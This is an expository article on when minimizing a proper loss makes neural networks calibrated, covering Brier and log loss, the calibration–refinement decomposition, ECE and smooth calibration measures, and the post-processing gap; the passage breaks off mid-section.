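# When minimizing a proper loss makes trained neural networks calibrated

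## Probabilities, calibration and proper losses

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 30 percent chance, 30 percent of them occur in the long run (Dawid, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 1982). The idea comes from the study of forecasting, especially weather forecasting. Neural networks also produce probabilities, such as for what an image shows or which word comes next in a text. Their developers usually train them by minimizing a proper loss, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Some networks are calibrated and others are badly overconfident, although one might expect this training to produce calibrated networks.

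### From an input to a probability

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and assigns it a label from a fixed list. A neural network does this with a long chain of arithmetic that uses numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The chain produces one real number per label, called a logit. Logits can be negative or greater than 1 and need not sum to 1, so a final step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With only two labels, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it into the probability of "yes". A logit of 0 becomes 50%, and a logit of 2.2 becomes about 90%.

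A language model is a classifier with a very long list of labels. The input is the text so far, and the labels are the tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary reduced to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network computes logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model's confidence is the probability of its top answer, here 0.44.

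Question answering works the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should get a high probability, and after "Charles", so should "Darwin". Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a single token (A, B, C or D) carries the whole answer, and the model's probabilities for those four tokens are a forecast of which one is right. Free-form answers are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and it isn't obvious which number should count as the probability of the answer.

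### Calibration is not accuracy

Take a yes-or-no question and write $y = 1$ if the answer turns out to be yes, $y = 0$ if no. The forecast for input $x$ is $f(x)$. The true probability, $f^*(x) = E[y \mid x]$, is the chance of a yes given that input; for a sharp photograph of a cat it is close to 1. (The symbol $E$ stands for an average over the cases the forecaster meets, and the bar means "among those cases where".) The forecaster is calibrated if

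$$E[y \mid f(x) = v] = v$$

for every value $v$ that it uses. Among all cases with the forecast $v$, the event happens a fraction $v$ of the time.

Calibration applies to groups of cases with the same forecast, not to single inputs. A forecaster can give very different inputs the same 70% forecast and still be calibrated, as long as the answer is yes for 70% of the group. Calibration also depends on the set of cases, so the same network can be calibrated on one collection of questions and miscalibrated on another.

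With more than two labels, calibration has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, confidence calibration, requires only that the model's top answer be right 80% of the time when the model is 80% confident in it, and likewise at other confidence levels. Full calibration requires that, among cases given the same list of probabilities, every label occur as often as the list predicts. Gruber and Buettner, in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022), warn that the weak version can give a false sense of security. A doctor may want to act on a small probability of an aggressive cancer even though another diagnosis is more likely, and confidence calibration guarantees nothing about that small probability.

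*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example that shows how little calibration requires. Suppose it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since each probability they give matches how often it rains on the days that receive it, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella. The second just reports the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. Anyone who knows the base rate can stay calibrated this way without learning anything else about the weather. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly but is not calibrated, because it rains on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days.

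Real forecasts tend to be somewhere in between. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was under 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecaster knew something, since higher forecasts went with more rain, but the highest forecasts were far too high. Brier advised adjusting the scale.

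### Losses that are lowest at the truth

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a scoring system that forecasters could not game. Under many systems of the time, a forecaster could get a better score by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier proposed the squared loss, $(y - v)^2$ for a forecast $v$ and an outcome $y$. Its average over many forecasts is the Brier score. (Brier's own formula adds the terms for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure.) The other loss that matters here is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is $-\ln v$ if the event occurs and $-\ln(1-v)$ if it doesn't.

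Both losses are proper. Suppose an event has true probability $q$. A loss is proper if the forecast $v = q$ minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other forecast does. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives this standard definition with the opposite sign, since it treats scores as rewards.

For the squared loss a line of algebra is enough. The event happens with probability $q$ and costs $(1-v)^2$; it fails to happen with probability $1-q$ and costs $v^2$. So the expected loss is

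$$q(1-v)^2 + (1-q)v^2 = (v-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not involve the forecast at all. The first is zero at $v = q$ and positive everywhere else.

For the log loss the expected value is $-q\ln v - (1-q)\ln(1-v)$. Its slope in $v$ is

$$-\frac{q}{v} + \frac{1-q}{1-v} = \frac{v-q}{v(1-v)},$$

which is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the lowest point is again at $v = q$. What remains there is the entropy of the event, the log-loss counterpart of $q(1-q)$.

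Many reasonable-looking losses are not strictly proper. One example is a loss equal to one minus the probability given to what happened. For an event with a 70% chance, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected loss of 0.30. This loss is improper because it pushes forecasts toward certainty. Counting wrong answers gives a loss that is proper but not strictly proper. For the same event, any forecast above 50% predicts "yes" and is wrong 30% of the time, whether the forecast was 51% or 99%. Training for accuracy alone therefore rewards only putting the forecast on the correct side of 50%.

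Language models are first trained with a strictly proper loss. Jurafsky and Martin describe the loss at each position as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "all" follows in the example above, the loss is $-\ln 0.44$, about 0.82; if "that" follows, it is about 2.5.

The argument for a single event also applies to a population of inputs. The expected loss at each input is lowest when the forecast equals that input's true probability, so the forecaster with the lowest expected loss overall is $f^*$. This forecaster is calibrated because, by definition, the event happens a fraction $v$ of the time among inputs whose true probability is $v$.

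### What the loss is made of

The expected squared loss of any forecaster, good or bad, splits into two parts:

$$E[(y-f)^2] = E\big[(f - E[y \mid f])^2\big] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid f)\big].$$

To see why, take all the cases with the same forecast $v$. The mean of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. For $y - v$, this is the variance of the outcomes in the group plus the squared gap between $v$ and the frequency in the group. Averaging over the groups gives the formula. Foster and Hart describe the forecaster as sorting the cases into bins and writing a label on each bin. The formula's first term, calibration, measures how wrong the labels are. The second, refinement, measures how mixed the outcomes are within the bins, and relabeling can't change it as long as different bins keep different labels.

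A forecaster might predict 90% for half of the cases, where the event happens 70% of the time, and 10% for the other half, where it happens 30% of the time. Each forecast is off by 0.2, so the calibration part of the squared loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The refinement part is the variance within each group, $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, which brings the total to 0.25. The event happens in half of all cases, so a forecaster that always predicts 50% also has a loss of 0.25, all of it refinement. The two losses are equal even though only the first forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Changing its 90% to 70% and its 10% to 30% removes the calibration part and lowers its loss to 0.21.

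| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Says 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

For users of a question-answering system, the first row means that answers marked 90% are wrong three times in ten instead of once in ten. Users who don't check those answers will accept three times as many errors as they expected. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that people may trust a precise number too much even when the model is well calibrated on average.

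In the last column of the table, the overconfident forecaster does worse by log loss than the one who knows only the base rate. Both losses are strictly proper, so they agree on the best possible forecast, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, argued more generally that one forecaster's poor calibration can outweigh another's lack of information, and that the ranking plausibly depends on the loss.

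The disagreement is easier to understand in terms of decisions. Suppose a person acts whenever the forecast is above some threshold $t$, with a penalty of $1-t$ for failing to act when the event happens and $t$ for acting when it doesn't. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) builds proper losses from these penalties, following a representation that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Schervish. Adding up the penalties over all thresholds with equal weight gives half the squared loss. Weighting each threshold by $1/(t(1-t))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1, gives the log loss. Log loss is therefore much more sensitive to decisions that depend on very high or very low probabilities, which is where the forecaster with the 90% and 10% labels goes wrong.

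Bröcker showed that the same split holds for any strictly proper loss and any finite number of labels. For log loss, the calibration part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and refinement is the average entropy of the outcome given the forecast. In the first row of the table, the calibration part is 0.15 and refinement is 0.61. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) restates refinement as the lowest loss achievable by applying a fixed function to each forecast, without looking at the input again. The calibration part is the loss that the best such function would remove. It is harder to estimate for a real network than the table suggests, because a network rarely outputs exactly the same number twice, so there are no ready-made groups to count.

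Even calibrated forecasts need not equal the true probabilities. Suppose the cases now labeled 70% are an even mixture of inputs with a true probability of 90% and inputs with a true probability of 50%. The 70% forecast is calibrated, but it doesn't match the true probability of any of these inputs. Of the 0.21 in refinement, 0.17 is randomness that no forecaster could remove, and 0.04 comes from grouping inputs that a better forecaster would distinguish. Statisticians call this second part the grouping loss.

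### Why the perfect forecaster settles nothing

Minimizing a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated forecaster. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, call the belief that it does folklore, and find a version of it in the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The argument for the belief is that the forecaster with the lowest proper loss, $f^*$, is calibrated. But training is limited to the forecasters that one network can express with some setting of its weights, which almost certainly do not include $f^*$. It also minimizes the loss on a finite sample instead of the whole population, and the optimization procedure, which changes the weights in small steps, may stop well short of the best setting.

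A network with an expected loss close to that of $f^*$ would be nearly calibrated. Neither part of the squared loss can fall below its value for $f^*$, so a network whose expected loss is within 0.01 of the minimum has a calibration part of at most 0.01. But the bound weakens as the gap in loss grows, and Błasiok and colleagues note that real networks are typically quite far from $f^*$. For a network with a loss 0.1 above the minimum, the bound allows a typical difference of more than 30 percentage points between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies of the labels.

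Yet many such networks are well calibrated. In the evidence Błasiok and colleagues review, the small networks of the early 2000s were calibrated, the much larger image classifiers of the mid-2010s were not, and many later image classifiers and language models are again. All of them were typically trained on proper losses. Distance from the perfect forecaster $f^*$ can't explain this pattern, because a network can be far from $f^*$ with all of the distance in refinement and none in calibration. We still need to explain why training would remove the calibration part of the loss while leaving so much of the refinement part. Błasiok and colleagues propose an explanation based on how much a simple correction to the trained network's outputs could still lower the loss.

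## Measuring how far forecasts are from calibrated

No real network satisfies the definition of calibration exactly, so a claim that one is well calibrated needs a measure of how far it is from calibrated. Researchers disagree about which measure to use. The most popular is expected calibration error, but its ranking of two models can change with a setting that has nothing to do with either model. The theorem that links calibration to training uses smooth calibration error instead.

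### Reliability diagrams and binned ECE

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the basic tool to weather forecasters of around 1920, who grouped their forecasts and tabulated how often it rained in each group. A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident classifier's points lie below it.

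For a classifier with many labels, the usual diagram covers only the top answer. Every case becomes a yes-or-no question (was the top answer right?), and the model's confidence is the forecast. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, and someone sorts the answers by confidence into five bins of equal width. The lowest bin is empty. The others might look like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
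|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 100 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 40–60% | 200 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 60–80% | 200 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 80–100% | 500 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

Adding up the last column gives the binned expected calibration error, or binned ECE, which is 0.102. As a formula,

$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big|,$$

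where $n$ is the number of cases, $m$ the number of bins, $|B_i|$ the number of cases in bin $i$, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share of right answers in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ the mean confidence there. This system's confidence is off by about 10 percentage points on average. Since all the gaps point the same way, the result also equals the system's mean confidence (74.1%) minus its accuracy (63.9%).

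*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, recommends the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, for risk-averse uses. Here it is 0.14. *h-calibration* (2025) leaves this measure out of a long list because it depends on a single bin, which may hold very few cases.

Binned ECE is an attempt to estimate a quantity that involves no bins at all, the ECE proper:

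$$\mathrm{ECE}(f) = E\big[\,\big|E[y \mid f] - f\big|\,\big].$$

For each forecast value, the expected calibration error (ECE) takes the absolute gap between the forecast and the true frequency of the event, then averages these gaps over all cases. The forecaster from the previous section who gives 90% where the event happens 70% of the time and 10% where it happens 30% of the time has an ECE of 0.20.

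### The top answer, each class and the whole list

A table like the one above tests only confidence calibration. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident on every picture, and calls half of them cats and the other half dogs. It is right on 90% of the pictures it calls cats and 70% of those it calls dogs. Its top answers are right 80% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but 80% is 10 points too low for "cat" and 10 points too high for "dog". Class-wise calibration rules this out by requiring, for each label, that 80% of the pictures given an 80% probability of that label actually have it, and likewise for every other probability.

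A classifier can be class-wise calibrated and still be far from fully calibrated. Suppose it splits its probability evenly between cat and dog on one third of the pictures, between dog and fox on another third, and between fox and cat on the rest. The pictures in the first group are all cats, those in the second all dogs, and those in the third all foxes. Half of the pictures given a 50% probability of "cat" are cats, and the same holds for "dog" and "fox", so the classifier is class-wise calibrated. But full calibration depends on the whole list of probabilities, and it fails because every picture split between cat and dog is a cat.

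Gruber and Buettner proved that full calibration implies class-wise calibration, which in turn implies calibration of the top answer, but that the reverse implications can fail badly. For a ten-label classifier whose outputs can take every possible value, they show that some data make all the common top-answer and class-wise errors zero while the full error is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.41.

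Researchers mostly measure the top answer anyway because checking full calibration takes so many samples. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to tell a fully calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated, as measured by the distance described below, grows exponentially with the number of labels. This makes the check infeasible for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with a thousand labels. The remaining measures in this section are for yes-or-no forecasts, which include the confidence of a top answer.

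### What bins hide and what they invent

Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose half of the answers in the 80–100% bin have a confidence of 85% and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 95% and are right 85% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its gap is zero, although every forecast in it is off by 10 points. With unlimited data, binned ECE is therefore never higher than the true ECE.

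Narrow bins hold few answers, which makes binned ECE overestimate calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers at 80% confidence, all in one bin. By chance, the share of right answers will typically be about 6 points above or below 80%. Binned ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these misses do not cancel across bins, and the model gets an ECE of about 0.06 even though its true calibration error is zero. With 2,500 answers per bin, the spurious part falls to about 0.006. Gruber and Buettner found that this upward bias shrinks as the test set grows and is worst for well-calibrated models. This makes it harder to measure how much a correction helped, because the estimate inflates the corrected model's error most.

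Changing the number of bins reduces one problem but worsens the other, and no number is best for every dataset. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of cases instead of equal widths, which avoids nearly empty bins but doesn't remove the trade-off. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two experimental studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

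A better estimator cannot fully solve the problem either. Suppose a network's forecasts are all close to 50% and never repeat. In one case, each outcome is a coin flip, and the network is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, the forecast determines the outcome, but the outcome switches between yes and no so erratically as the forecast changes that the results look like coin flips. The average squared gap is near 0 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second. Because no forecast repeats, the sample looks the same in both cases, so any estimator must be off by about 0.125 in at least one of them. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state the general bound in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. For a network whose forecasts cover an interval around $c$, every estimator of the squared ECE has an average error of at least $c(1-c)/2$ for some distribution of the data, whatever the sample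 size. They add that ordinary classifiers rarely have such erratic reliability curves, and that assuming a less erratic curve makes estimation possible.

### Two forecasts near 50%

A third fault is in the ECE itself and would remain even with unlimited data. A small change in the forecasts can change the ECE a lot. Suppose two inputs are equally likely. One always has the label 1 and gets a forecast of 0.49, and the other always has the label 0 and gets a forecast of 0.51. Each forecast misses the frequency of its own group by 0.51, so the ECE is 0.51. If both forecasts move by 0.01, to 0.50, they form a single group in which the event happens half the time, and the ECE drops to zero.

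The binned ECE of these two forecasts depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal-width bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the forecasts, and the ECE is 0.51. With eleven, both forecasts fall in the middle bin, and the ECE is 0.

The example is artificial, but Błasiok and colleagues argue that real networks may have a similar problem. A network's output probably differs at least slightly for every input, and these meaningless differences can separate cases that belong together. Błasiok and colleagues expect ECE to greatly overstate the distance from calibration when this happens.

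### Smooth calibration error

The remedy is to stop treating 0.49 and 0.51 as unrelated numbers. Smooth calibration error does this by limiting how quickly a test of the forecasts can change from one forecast to the next. Its definition is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{w}\; E\big[w(f)\,(y - f)\big],$$

where $w$ ranges over all functions from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ with slope at most 1, and the supremum is the largest value that any such $w$ can reach or approach.

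The formula can be read as a bet. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the event happens and its price is the forecast. A gambler who buys $w(v)$ tickets whenever the forecast is $v$ (a negative number means selling) earns $w(f)(y-f)$ each time. Against a calibrated forecaster, every strategy breaks even on average. If the gambler can choose any stakes between −1 and 1, the best strategy is to buy one ticket wherever the forecast is too low and sell one wherever it is too high. The average profit from this strategy is the ECE. Smooth calibration error is the best average profit when similar forecasts must also get similar stakes.

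In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, the average profit is

$$\tfrac12\, w(0.49)(0.51) + \tfrac12\, w(0.51)(-0.51) = 0.255\,\big(w(0.49) - w(0.51)\big).$$

If the stakes are unrestricted, the bracket can reach 2, which gives the ECE of 0.51. If their slope is at most 1, the bracket cannot exceed 0.02, so the smooth calibration error is about 0.005.

For the forecaster who gives 90% and 10%, the profit is $0.1\,(w(0.1) - w(0.9))$. The two forecasts are 0.8 apart, so the slope limit keeps the bracket to at most 0.8, and the smooth calibration error is 0.08, compared with an ECE of 0.20. The slope limit lowers the gambler's profit here because the forecaster errs in opposite directions at the two ends. When every forecast errs in the same direction, as with a classifier whose confidence is too high at every level, a constant stake maximizes the profit and the two measures agree.

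One can estimate the smooth error from a sample by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. One sorts the forecasts, assigns an unknown stake to each, and finds the stakes with the highest average profit, subject to the limit on how much neighboring stakes may differ. Błasiok and colleagues show that the program's size grows only in proportion to the number of cases. The slope limit also keeps the stakes from fitting chance variation in individual outcomes, which is what makes narrow bins unreliable.

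### The nearest calibrated forecaster

The slope limit may look like an arbitrary convenience. Błasiok and colleagues justified it by first asking what a calibration measure ought to approximate. Their answer is the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecaster:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \min_{g\ \text{calibrated}} E\,|f - g|.$$

For the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the nearest calibrated forecaster always gives 0.50, and the distance is 0.01.

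This distance depends on the inputs as well as on the forecasts and outcomes. In the earlier example of a forecaster that gives 90% or 10%, if the inputs don't distinguish among the 90% cases or among the 10% cases, the nearest calibrated forecaster gives 70% and 30%, at a distance of 0.20. The same forecasts and outcomes could also arise if 22% of the 90% cases were of a recognizable kind for which the answer is always no, and 22% of the 10% cases were of a kind for which it is always yes. In that case, a forecaster that gives 50% for both kinds and leaves all other forecasts unchanged is calibrated. It differs from the original by 0.4 on 22% of the cases, a distance of about 0.09.

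Błasiok and colleagues call the smallest distance compatible with such a list the lower distance and the largest the upper distance. Here they are 0.09 and 0.20. The upper distance is the distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster that post-processing can produce, where post-processing means applying a fixed function to each forecast. The upper distance can be much larger than the lower distance, but it is never more than four times the square root of the lower distance.

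Their main result on smooth calibration error is that it always lies between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance. For the upper bound, take a calibrated forecaster $g$, against whom every betting strategy breaks even. Replacing $g$ by $f$ changes the profit $w(g)(y-g)$ by at most $2|f-g|$, because the change in price and the change in stake each contribute at most $|f-g|$, the second because of the slope limit. So no strategy can earn more than twice the distance between $f$ and $g$. For the lower bound, they show that if $f$ is far from every calibrated forecaster, some strategy with limited slope must earn a profit. Finding the smallest change to the forecasts that makes them calibrated is a linear program, and its dual has the same optimal value. Rescaling the dual's solution gives the strategy.

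Later results suggest that a direct estimate of the distance is unlikely to replace smooth calibration error. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the true distance exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for it, and that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows with the number of possible inputs. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show that estimating the upper distance more tightly than the square-root bound also requires more samples as the number of distinct forecasts grows.

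Błasiok and colleagues prove that binned ECE plus the bin width is never smaller than the upper distance, so people who want to keep their bins can still get a guarantee. With eleven bins, this sum is 0.09 for the example near 50%, while binned ECE alone gives a misleading zero.

### SmoothECE

Smooth calibration error has no accompanying diagram, and Błasiok and Nakkiran suspect that this is partly why binned ECE has stayed popular. Their alternative, SmoothECE, comes with a reliability diagram. SmoothECE is a different quantity from smooth calibration error, despite the similar name.

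SmoothECE replaces hard-edged bins with a sliding average. At each point $t$ between 0 and 1, it adds up the errors $y - f$ of all cases, with weights that fall along a bell curve as the forecast $f$ gets further from $t$. Errors with opposite signs cancel only if their forecasts are close together. Integrating the absolute value of this sum over all $t$ gives the error at that level of smoothing. The matching diagram plots a sliding average of the outcomes instead of one point per bin.

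Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the width $\sigma$ of the bell curve so that the error equals $\sigma$, and they report that value. Exactly one width satisfies this condition, because more smoothing never increases the error. The reported value lies between half the lower distance to calibration and twice the square root of that distance. For the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the two bell curves nearly cancel, and the value is about 0.06.

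| Measure | Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 | Forecasts of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Binned ECE, 10 bins | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Binned ECE, 11 bins | 0 | 0.20 |
| Distance to calibration | 0.01 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| SmoothECE | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The measures give fairly similar values for the second forecaster, whose errors are large and whose forecasts are far apart, but very different values for the first. A figure of 0.05 therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

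Smoothing is not always better than binning. Błasiok and Nakkiran concede that well-aligned bins are a very reasonable choice for one of their test cases, 346 daily rain forecasts for the Finnish city of Tampere. These forecasts are all multiples of 10%, so each distinct value can have its own bin.

### Better estimates and fairer comparisons

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is on fixing ECE rather than replacing it. Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases by forecast, multiply each case's error $y - f$ by its neighbor's error, and average the products, which requires no bins. Neighbors have almost the same forecast, but their outcomes vary independently, so the random variation cancels on average and leaves the squared gap between forecast and actual frequency. The expected result never exceeds the squared ECE, and it comes close if the reliability curve isn't too jagged. The assumption-free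 guarantee is loose. With 10,000 cases, it limits the error to at most about 0.03 with 95% probability, but an ECE of 0.20 is only 0.04 when squared. In their simulations and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, the method came closer to the true value than binning did.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use held-out data to make what amounts to the unrestricted bet above. They fit a correction to one part of the data, use it to judge whether each forecast in the rest is too high or too low, bet accordingly, and report the average profit. Because the outcomes they bet on do not influence the stakes, the expected profit cannot exceed the true ECE, so the estimate is biased downward, unlike the upward-biased binning estimate. A better correction brings the estimate closer to the true ECE. On test problems built from real classifiers with a known true error, V-ECE was among the most accurate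 of 17 estimators for yes-or-no forecasts and the most accurate of five for forecasts over more than two labels.

Researchers often only need to know whether a correction improved a given model, and they can find out without estimating calibration error. If the correction never merges two different forecasts, refinement stays the same, and the drop in a proper loss equals the drop in its calibration part. An average loss is easy to estimate. Gruber and Buettner found this method reliable at every size of test set they tried, while the usual estimators could badly overestimate or underestimate the improvement. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to compare dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments. The loss also penalizes corrections that throw information away. The method doesn't work for comparing two different networks, because their losses also differ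 in refinement.

Two networks can have the same reliability curve but different ECEs because one makes its miscalibrated forecasts less often. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, regard this as a defect of ECE and propose a measure that depends less on how often each forecast occurs. In their experiments, it ranked models more consistently, including on data that differed from the training data (distribution shift). Whether weighting by frequency is a defect depends on the purpose, since someone who will use a model on the mix of cases it was tested on has good reason to care less about forecasts it rarely makes.

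### What a small smooth error is worth to a user

The low score for the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 may seem too generous. Suppose label 1 means rain. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will then carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) uses nearly the same example to argue that a forecaster can be very close to calibrated and still be useless, or worse, to people who act on a threshold. By contrast, a low ECE does limit this harm, because as long as the stakes are bounded, people lose at most a fixed multiple of the ECE by taking the forecasts at face value.

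Adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them fixes this. If the noise is uniform between −0.07 and 0.07, each forecast lands on either side of 50% fairly often, and the person with the umbrella is right 43% of the time instead of never. Hartline and colleagues prove that suitable noise turns a distance to calibration of $\varepsilon$ into an ECE of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and that no other post-processing can guarantee a better order.

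Gopalan and colleagues extend the guarantee to all bounded proper losses. If uniform noise between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ is added to the forecasts, no function of the noisy forecasts can lower the expected loss by more than a constant times $\sigma + \mathrm{smCE}/\sigma$. This bound is smallest when $\sigma$ is about the square root of the smooth error, so a smooth error of 0.0001 requires noise of about one percentage point. The guarantee is limited to functions of the noisy forecasts because someone who saw the original forecasts could swap 0.49 and 0.51 and be right every day.

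The swap moves each forecast by only 0.02, and it helps so much only because the umbrella decision changes abruptly at 50%. The squared loss has no such threshold, and the same swap lowers it only from 0.26 to 0.24. For the squared loss, smooth calibration error does track the post-processing gap, which is how much a correction that changes gradually with the forecast could still lower the loss.

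## Why calibration means that no simple correction lowers the loss

A developer can try to lower a trained network's expected loss by post-processing its predictions instead of retraining it. If only 70% of the answers given 90% confidence are right, relabeling them 70% lowers the loss. If the network is already calibrated, no such relabeling helps. Błasiok and colleagues (2023) proved that a network is close to calibrated exactly when no simple correction would lower its expected loss by much. This condition doesn't involve the perfect forecaster $f^*$, so a network can meet it while its loss is still far above the minimum.

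### The exact case

For every strictly proper loss $\ell$, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function $\kappa$ lowers its expected loss:

$$E[\ell(y, f)] \le E[\ell(y, \kappa(f))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa : [0,1] \to [0,1].$$

Suppose first that the forecaster is calibrated. Then the event happens in a fraction $v$ of the cases with forecast $v$. Post-processing gives all of these cases the same new forecast, $\kappa(v)$. For an event with probability $v$, the expected value of a proper loss is lowest at the forecast $v$, so changing the forecast to $\kappa(v)$ can't lower the average loss on these cases. This is true for every $v$, so the average loss over all cases can't fall either.

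Now suppose that the forecaster is not calibrated, so that for some share of the cases the forecast $v$ differs from the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. Let $\kappa$ replace every forecast with this frequency, $\kappa(v) = E[y \mid f = v]$. This lowers the expected value of a strictly proper loss wherever the two numbers differ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The overall expected loss therefore falls by the calibration part of the loss.

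Only the second half, that a miscalibrated forecaster can lower the loss by relabeling, needs the loss to be strictly proper. If the loss only counts wrong answers, a forecaster who gives 99% to events that happen 70% of the time is miscalibrated but can't lower the loss by relabeling.

Gopalan and colleagues credit Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with first showing, in 1998, that post-processing can't improve a calibrated forecaster. Foster and Vohra worked with the squared loss and, according to Błasiok and colleagues, with corrections that change only one forecast value. Such corrections are enough for the squared loss when the forecaster uses finitely many values, since each value contributes separately to the calibration part of the loss.

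A forecaster is locally optimal if post-processing can't improve it much. "Local" means that the comparison covers only forecasters one can get by post-processing. A locally optimal network can still have a nonzero gradient, in which case some small change to its weights lowers the loss to first order. Suppose a network outputs 50% every day in the earlier example, where it rains on every odd day. The network is calibrated, and no function of its constant output improves on its squared loss of 0.25. But if it receives the date as an input, changing its weights to raise the forecast on odd days would lower the loss, so its gradient need not be zero. Conversely, a miscalibrated network's gradient can be zero even though post-processing would help, if no small change to the weights produces the correction it needs.

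Some models can easily satisfy the exact condition. A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the same forecast to all inputs that end up in the same leaf. Post-processing only changes the numbers on the leaves, so the result is another tree of the same shape. A tree whose leaf values minimize the expected loss is therefore calibrated, even if its questions separate the cases badly. For neural networks, Błasiok and colleagues use a weaker condition that considers only corrections that change gradually, because an arbitrary post-processing function can jump up and down between neighboring forecasts, and a network can't be expected to compute such jumps.

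### The post-processing gap

Another reason to exclude jumps is that allowing them would make the possible reduction in loss a poor measure of the distance from calibration. In the earlier example, the event always happens when the forecast is 0.49 and never happens when it is 0.51. Changing 0.49 to 1 and 0.51 to 0 removes the entire squared loss, even though the smooth calibration error of the original forecasts is only 0.005.

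Błasiok and colleagues write the new forecast as the old one plus a correction, $\kappa(v) = v + \eta(v)$. They require that $\eta$ have slope at most 1 in either direction and that the new forecast stay between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the most that such a correction can lower the expected squared loss:

$$\mathrm{pGap}(f) = E\big[(y-f)^2\big] - \inf_{\kappa}\, E\big[(y-\kappa(f))^2\big],$$

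where the infimum is the lowest value that the allowed functions $\kappa$ can reach or approach.

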